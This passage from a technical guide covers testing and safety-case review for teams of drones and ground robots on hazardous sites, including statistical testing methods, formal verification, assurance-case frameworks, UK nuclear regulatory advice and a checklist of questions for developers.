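| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

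The classical calculation gives 2,995, so strong earlier evidence removes the need for most of the testing, while weak evidence increases the amount needed. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the classical method requires 275 million fatality-free miles to support the claim that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10% confidence.

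The reduction in testing is only as well justified as the prior confidence. Nobody could justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for a ground robot that depends on a drone with a measured miss rate of 5%. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the target, no matter how long the trial runs.

Failures also increase the amount of testing needed, and how much they increase it depends on how the team records them. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that fails once after a long failure-free period. If the log records only "failure", a finite amount of further success restores the assessor's confidence. If it records whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, and the assessor can't set a minimum probability for each type, that confidence may never be restored, however much success follows. Because the less detailed log gives a more optimistic assessment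 of the same event, an air-ground team should record whether each failure was a missed drop, a false drop or a misplaced one, and whether the ground robot's own sensors detected it.

### A new site or new software

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much testing carries over when a car moves to another city. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city. It needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million more if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has direct prior confidence that the car meets its target in the new city.

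*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with difficult conditions falling from 14% to 9% of situations. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

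When an air-ground team moves from a tidy mock site to a collapsed building, testers have no good reason to assume that conditions there are at least as good. They should measure the drone's miss rate again and treat the old results as evidence about the team's software and radios.

The same calculation can cover a software update only if there are good reasons to believe the new version is no worse. After an update to the drone's detector, the team also has to measure joint misses again.

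### Making rare failures common in simulation

Another way to reduce testing, called *importance sampling*, is to simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for the difference. If a situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in reality and $Q(x)$ in the simulation, each failure in that situation counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ failures.

Suppose leaves cover 1% of drops at a site but 50% of those in the simulation. A failure at a leaf-covered drop counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and a failure at any other drop as $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. If 1,000 simulated encounters produce 200 failures with leaves and one without, the estimated failure rate is

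$$\frac{200 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 1.98}{1000} \approx 0.6\%$$

An ordinary simulation of 1,000 encounters would include only about ten leaf-covered drops. But a single failure without leaves accounts for a third of this estimate, so the team would need more runs to make it precise. The estimate also depends on how common leaves are assumed to be. If they actually cover 5% of drops, the same simulated failures imply a failure rate of about 2.2%.

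*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method because serious road accidents are too rare to study through ordinary driving, even in simulation. In Part II, they tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps in which other drivers behaved dangerously more often than normal. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times that of human drivers. The laps also exposed a bug that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

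In an earlier test with the same simulator, *TeraSim* (2025) found 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. Both tests gave the driving software the true positions of everything around it, so the results measure its decisions but not its perception, where inherited errors begin. A simulation of an air-ground team would need a realistic model of the drone's mistakes, including drops that it misses in every photograph.

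### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers a sample of situations, whereas *formal verification* uses mathematics to check every situation in a model. The decision rules of the example ground robot would make a small model. Suppose its map marks the next cell as clear, dangerous or unscouted, the radio is working or not, the drone is trusted or suspect, and the robot is in one of four driving modes. That makes $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 48$ states. Model-checking software can examine them all and prove, for example, that

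$$AG(\text{enter cell} \rightarrow \text{cell marked clear})$$

meaning that the robot never enters a cell unless its map marks the cell as clear. A faulty rule for lost radio contact would show up here even if it never came up in a trial. But the proof takes the map as given, so a missed drop doesn't contradict it.

Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, describe the same limit in nuclear work. Their example is a robot that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and finds liquid leaking towards it. Engineers can prove that its software always takes the right considerations into account, given the information it has, but not what effect its decision will have. The robot may also lack the sensors to tell a harmful spill from water.

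For a planetary or inspection rover, Fisher and colleagues suggest putting the high-level decisions into one software component. Model checkers can then examine that component's program directly, while other methods cover the neural networks that interpret images. They also cite work on runtime monitors that check whether the surroundings still match the assumptions behind a proof. The example team could compare the edges the drone reports with those the ground robot later detects, to monitor the assumption that the drone places every edge to within 2.1 m.

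Model checkers can also calculate probabilities, but these depend on the failure rates that engineers supply. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, estimated these rates conservatively from a real deployment of underwater robots. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), which also studies an underwater robot, points out that existing methods handle uncertain rates poorly. An assessor can at least try a range of rates. For example, if the drone's miss rate is between 3% and 8%, the chance of at least one miss in 20 drops is between 46% and 81%.

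Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* that no single method is enough and that engineers should combine proofs, simulation and physical tests. Their case studies include a firefighting drone. For an air-ground team, engineers can sensibly prove that the rules for using the map are correct and measure how often the map is wrong.

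### From simulation to the field

*aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), which describes software for simulating and flying drones, argues that much of the gap between simulated and real performance arises where separate pieces of software and hardware meet. People often blame inaccurate physics instead, such as a poor model of the air under a drone's rotors. An air-ground team has more of these connections because its vehicles also connect to each other. For example, a simulator that gives both vehicles the same coordinates will never reveal a mix-up between true and magnetic north.

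There is little direct evidence on the size of this gap for air-ground teams. Farrell and colleagues tested their golf cart and drones in the field as a proof of concept, and used simulation to study route planning separately from detection. The simulated runs can show that the planner uses correct information well, but not how it performs with the drones' real detection errors, or with positions that Farrell and colleagues say are typically accurate to about a metre without correction signals.

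A team can measure the gap between simulation and reality by building a simulated copy of its mock site and running the same routes in both. It should compare the drone's miss rate, the position errors and the message delays separately, because mission success rates can be similar even when these errors differ. If the simulated drone misses 5 drops in 100 and the real one misses 12, the team should put the real errors into the simulator and repeat the fault-injection tests before relying on their results.

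## Judging the safety argument for a hazardous site

By the end of testing, a developer has failure rates, logs and perhaps some proofs. The owner of a damaged building has to decide whether this robot team may enter in these conditions to do this job. An assurance case is the argument connecting the test results to that decision, and the reviewer has to check whether it is sound.

### The parts of a case

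A safety case starts with a *claim*, a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the ground robot drives over an edge on no more than 1 run in 100". *Evidence* means the tests, analyses and records that support the claim. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough, and it usually divides the claim into smaller ones. *Assumptions* are statements the case relies on without proof, for example that nobody else is on the site. *Counter-evidence* is anything that suggests the claim is false. A *defeater* is a specific reason for doubt, and a good case lists the known ones with the developer's answer to each.

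The argument is often weaker than the evidence, but reviewers tend to spend their time on the evidence. For example, a thousand successful flights are good evidence that a drone flies well, but they don't show how often it fails to detect holes.

### A case for the example team

Suppose the site owner will accept an accident on 1 run in 100, and the ground robot always drives at 1 m/s so that its own sensors provide a second check. The developer first claims that the robots meet this limit on any dry, level ground with up to 20 drops. Tests with leaf-covered drops show that they don't. When leaves cover a tenth of the drops, both vehicles miss the same 3.4% of drops, which means an accident on about half of all runs.

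The developer then narrows the claim to ground without leaves or anything else that hides a drop. There, the drone misses 1% of drops and the ground robot 2%. The top claim now rests on four smaller ones:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Misses at most 1% of drops and places reported edges to within 2.1 m | Flights over surveyed drops | Position fixes are accurate to 0.5 m and 1.5° |
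| Ground robot | Detects at least 98% of drops from 1 m and stops within 0.75 m | Detection and braking trials on similar ground | Ground is level |
| Exchange | Each report arrives in time and means the same to both vehicles; the robot enters only scouted cells | Fault injection; comparison with surveyed markers | Nobody changes either vehicle's software |
| Fallback | If reports stop or look suspect, the robot stops before unscouted ground and the drone lands clear of it | Trials of all 16 combinations of modes | Waiting on the site is safe |

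The safety argument is that the robot goes over an edge only if both vehicles miss the same drop. If their misses on clear ground are independent, both miss 0.02% of drops, which amounts to a shared miss on 0.4% of runs. The remaining allowance for failures of the exchange and the fallback is 0.6% of runs.

None of the four rows supports the claim of independence, so the developer needs a trial in which both vehicles meet the same drops. Supporting the top claim with 95% confidence by trials alone would take about 300 runs without an accident.

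Narrowing the claim also means that someone has to inspect the ground for leaves before each run, and that the team needs a rule for what to do if the wind blows some in. If nobody can inspect the ground without walking among the drops, the narrower claim is no use at this site.

### Two approved vehicles and an unapproved team

Suppose two companies supply the vehicles, and each has an approved safety case. The drone's case shows that the drone flies safely and misses 5% of drops. The ground robot's case shows that the robot avoids every hazard on its map. Both may be correct, but neither includes a claim that the drone's map is good enough for the ground robot to drive on. The ground robot's developer listed this as an assumption, but the drone's developer never promised it.

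Each company may also rely on the other's vehicle in its own safety case. The drone's developer argues that a 5% miss rate is acceptable because the ground robot detects 90% of drops, and the ground robot's developer argues that a 10% miss rate is acceptable because the drone reports 95%. Both calculate a joint miss rate of 0.5%. A reviewer who reads the two cases may take the matching figures as confirmation, but they match because both companies multiplied the same two numbers. The measured joint miss rate on a site with some leaf cover is 3.4%.

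The loop between maps and position fixes can reappear in the two robots' safety cases. The drone's case may guarantee accurate maps if the ground robot's fixes are accurate, while the ground robot's case guarantees accurate fixes if the maps are accurate. Both guarantees hold even when the maps and fixes are all wrong, so without an outside position source they don't show that either is accurate.

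*I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) notes that the connected components of such systems usually each have their own safety arguments, and draws on earlier work on "interlocking" safety cases for unmanned vehicles sharing airspace. For two vehicles, interlocking would mean matching every assumption in one case to a claim in the other that is supported by evidence. Any unmatched assumption belongs in a third case, for the team, with a named owner.

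### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Developers can use an existing structure for a safety case. The University of York's method for machine-learning components is the most detailed of the three main ones. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with part of the argument, drawn in a standard graphical notation, which the developer fills in with evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which works through the whole process for a system that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 items of safety evidence.

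The second stage turns a requirement on the vehicle into one that a model can meet. In one example, a car 50 m from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. For the example drone, the requirement to "report the edges of drops" might become a limit on how far the outline in the photograph may fall short of the real edge, with the rest of the 2.1 m left for errors in position.

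AMLAS takes the vehicle's own safety requirements as an input. The argument explicitly assumes that somebody else has set them correctly, and Hawkins and colleagues refer the reader to the whole system's safety case for proof. A drone's detector could therefore have a flawless AMLAS case built on a requirement that nobody checked against the ground robot's needs.

The guidance does touch on information from outside sources. In a cancer-screening example, a model receives images from several types of X-ray machine that may perform differently, so the developer has to define which types and settings are allowed. A ground robot whose software learned from one drone's maps needs the same kind of restriction on the drone's camera, altitude and software version. Hawkins and colleagues also allow a developer to set lower requirements for a model when other components provide redundancy, but they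 mention only components that do not use machine learning, so the two companies that counted each other's detectors as redundancy would not qualify.

SACE, also from York, covers the autonomous system as a whole. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which adapts it for trains, describes an iterative, eight-stage process that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. SACE suits complex but known places, so it fits a mapped nuclear plant better than a newly collapsed building. For an air-ground team, the result depends on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If the boundary encloses only the ground robot, the drone counts as part of the environment and nobody has to improve it. The analyst should therefore include both vehicles and the radio link.

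UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. Its chapter on data and networking is the natural place to deal with a partner's messages. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, found that much of UL 4600 overlaps with older safety standards. Adelard saw more value in its lists of "pitfalls", which a reviewer can use to find defeaters. Further pitfalls for an air-ground team could include treating a blank cell as clear or assuming that two detectors with different names make different mistakes.

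### Advice for nuclear and other hazardous sites

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the design to the company responsible for the site, the *dutyholder*. The dutyholder must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. ONR's 2021 study concludes that, because AI adds complexity, the safety case will very probably have to show that the job needs AI. For the example team, a reviewer would first ask whether an existing site plan or a camera on a pole could replace the drone's detector.

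*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper linked to the UK's Robotics and AI in Nuclear (RAIN) programme, recommends placing a "governor" that is simpler and easier to analyse between any unpredictable component and the rest of the system. If the ground robot's governor relied on the drone's map, it would be no more likely than the planner to reject a false "clear".

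Other principles in the white paper are more relevant to robots that rely on each other's sensing. Site experts should help build any map used for planning, because the plans can be only as correct as the map. The robot should keep checking the map against its surroundings and, if the map is wrong, update it or alert a person. The paper also treats a remote-control link as part of the system, so the developer has to show that the link is safe. The same reasoning applies to a link that carries a partner vehicle's observations, although the white paper has no principle about such data.

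*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard's later work for ONR, rates AI failures by their effect on safety and by whether a monitor or a person would notice them. A failure with a significant effect on safety is a medium risk if it is noticeable and a high risk if the output is plausible but wrong. A missed drop is a high risk because the map looks normal.

The *Route Map* also ranks systems by autonomy, and a mixed team could easily end up in the wrong category. A drone that only sends maps would rank low because it only supplies information. But Adelard warns that even an informative system can be high-risk if it could mislead operators about critical decisions. In the example team, the ground robot acts on the map without an operator in between. The drone's detector should therefore get the same rating as the decisions that depend on it.

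Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) gives the advice that best addresses the gap in the safety argument between two approved vehicles. It advises developers to model the whole system before analysing the AI, including linked systems, data sources and the people involved, and to look for technical or "interpretational" mismatches where these meet. The confusion between true and magnetic north is one such mismatch.

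ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of AI together. It cites research that has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. However, ONR now sees signs that careful design of the surrounding system may make an adequate safety case possible in some applications. The report is not a formal regulatory position.

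Careful design here mostly means *defence in depth*, several independent layers of protection that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. In one proposal, AI picks out certain items of nuclear waste, currently with about 80% detection performance. According to the report, a gamma detector that uses no AI then checks the radioactivity of the items the AI has identified. A reviewer would want to know what happens to an item the AI misses, since the detector may never check it. Similarly, a ground robot that inspects only the drops on its map will never find a drop that the map leaves out.

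ONR makes two further points that matter more with two suppliers than with one. Moving an AI system to a new application requires a new assessment of its safety case, though general lessons may carry over. The dutyholder also stays legally accountable even if suppliers keep their training data confidential. Without knowing what data the drone's detector was trained on, the dutyholder cannot judge whether the ground robot's detector misses the same things.

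*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Manchester with six UK bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. Participants wanted safety cases to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, state assumptions about the system and its surroundings, and show that the safety system is independent of the AI. This independence is hard to show if the ground robot's emergency braking uses the drone's map.

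In one of the workshop's scenarios, a drone surveys a railway for landslips, and its findings guide a ground robot's inspection. The group that discussed it raised trespassers, theft, off-the-shelf parts and the danger of the robot straying into areas where trains run. The report records no discussion of errors passing from the drone's survey to the ground robot. In the nuclear scenario, where the robot receives a detailed map of inspection points, participants did warn that mapping errors could lead to missed inspections.

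An earlier nuclear trial, covered in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, used mock safety cases for AI that helps robots work in constrained spaces. A mock case covering both a drone and a ground robot would be a low-effort way to start on the same questions.

### Rules that divide the team

Most law treats the two vehicles as separate products. For the drone, many aviation authorities use or adapt the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, an international group of authorities. SORA rates the danger a flight poses to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and sets requirements to match. It does not rate the danger that an error in the drone's map poses to the ground robot, so a drone that flies perfectly but misses a hole can pass.

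SORA requires external services that support the flight to be adequate. If the drone gets its position from the ground robot, a reviewer could apply that requirement to the position fixes. The requirement would still not cover the map that the ground robot gets from the drone.

In the European Union, the ground robot comes under machinery law. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires that connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, which could apply to a drone that sends maps. However, the requirement appears under protection against corruption, so it may not cover a map that arrives uncorrupted but is wrong.

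Functional safety standards, which deal with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, have begun to cover AI. Adelard's *Characterisation* lists ISO/IEC 5469 (2024), on AI in safety functions generally, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles. But the *Route Map* says AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for an assessment.

Compliance with a standard can also be weak evidence of safety. ONR's 2021 study criticises ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving, because it excludes sensors that use machine learning and requires only about five tests. Even if those tests were chosen at random, passing all five would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

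The US Department of Defense published guidance in 2025 on testing systems that contain AI and on protecting them from cyberattack. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Trends*, a trade magazine article that consists mostly of suppliers' views, describes the testing guidebook as covering strategy, planning, execution and analysis, with testing that continues after a system enters service. One supplier gives mine clearing as an example of sensors working together, and says that combining systems from different manufacturers adds further complexity. The article treats this mainly as a matter of common interfaces, which let the ground robot read the drone's messages but don't ensure that those messages are correct.

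SORA and the Machinery Regulation each cover part of the exchange, but neither requires an assessment of how often the drone's map is wrong in a way that endangers the ground robot. On a British nuclear site, the dutyholder has to assess this, because it must justify the whole activity and not just the products. On sites without such a duty, the buyer should use the contract to require a safety case for the robots as a team, before choosing the vehicles.

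### The dispute over assurance cases

Some safety researchers doubt that assurance cases make systems safer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms from earlier work: engineers get little guidance on building a sound argument, cases suffer from confirmation bias, their value depends on the regulatory culture around them, and they express confidence and uncertainty badly.

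Confirmation bias is the most serious of these. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Leveson makes this objection and argues that analysts should look for ways the system could be unsafe. The best-known example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed it was safe anyway.

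A developer can build a persuasive safety case from real missions by leaving out the bad ones. Suppose a robot team has an accident on 14% of its missions. If the developer runs 20 missions and reports them all, the chance that all 20 are accident-free is 5%. If the developer runs 30 and explains away the bad ones as setup problems, the chance of having 20 good ones to present is more than 99%.

Defenders reply that this is a fault of badly made cases. The Nimrod review recommended making cases shorter and concentrating them on the main risks, rather than abolishing them. Defenders also argue that there is no alternative, because checking a product against a detailed standard requires a good standard, and AI usually lacks one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls an assurance case "the most suitable method"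 for increasingly autonomous systems, though it also notes that European aviation guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases at the time.

Newer methods try to make doubts part of the safety argument. Adelard's Assurance 2.0, for example, has developers search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. This helps only if somebody is motivated to find serious defeaters, and developers close to a deadline have an incentive not to.

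Supporters and critics of assurance cases both argue mainly from individual accidents and professional experience. Comparing accident rates would settle little, because industries that require assurance cases differ from other industries in so many ways. For air-ground teams, the critics' worry seems well founded, because successful missions are the easiest evidence to collect and reveal the least about rare missed hazards. But without a case for the team, nobody would have to write down that the ground robot depends on the map being correct. A sensible compromise is to keep the case and pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in it, with enough time on the mock site to hide drops that the developer doesn't know about.

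### Questions for the developer

A reviewer can learn a lot by asking the developer a few direct questions. Each answer in the right-hand column is a reason to refuse permission until the developer has a better answer.

| Question | Refuse if the answer is |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the drone's map being good enough for the ground robot? | "Each supplier is responsible for its own vehicle." |
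| What does the ground robot do at a cell that nobody has scouted? | "It treats the cell as clear." |
| How often do both vehicles miss the same hazard? | The two miss rates multiplied together, with no joint trial |
| What happens if the drone leaves out one real drop and reports everything else correctly? | "The monitor would catch it," with no test that deleted a drop |
| Can the ground robot stop within the range of its own sensors? | "No," unless the drone's measured miss rate is low enough by itself |
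| Does either vehicle ever receive its own position estimate back? | "We haven't checked." |
| Which parts of the fallback use the partner's data? | "The emergency braking uses the shared map." |
| How many trials did you run, and what happened in the ones you left out? | Anything less than a complete list |
| What has changed since the trials? | A new detector or a new kind of ground, with no new measurements |
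| What can the supervisor see that the software can't? | "The combined map." |
| What result would make you withdraw the claim? | "Nothing we expect to see." |

The reviewer should ask for the record behind each answer, because a developer who knows the safety literature will know which answers are expected. For the question about a deleted drop, the record is the test log, which should show where the drop was, when the software flagged the drone, and how far the ground robot had driven by then.

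Refusal can be partial. ONR suggests applying stricter controls while an AI system's reliability is uncertain, and relaxing them if experience shows they are unnecessary. The example team might get permission for supervised runs at 1 m/s on ground that someone has inspected for leaves, with physical barriers in front of the deepest drops. Those runs would also count toward the 300 runs that the full claim needs, if the team treats prevented falls as failures.
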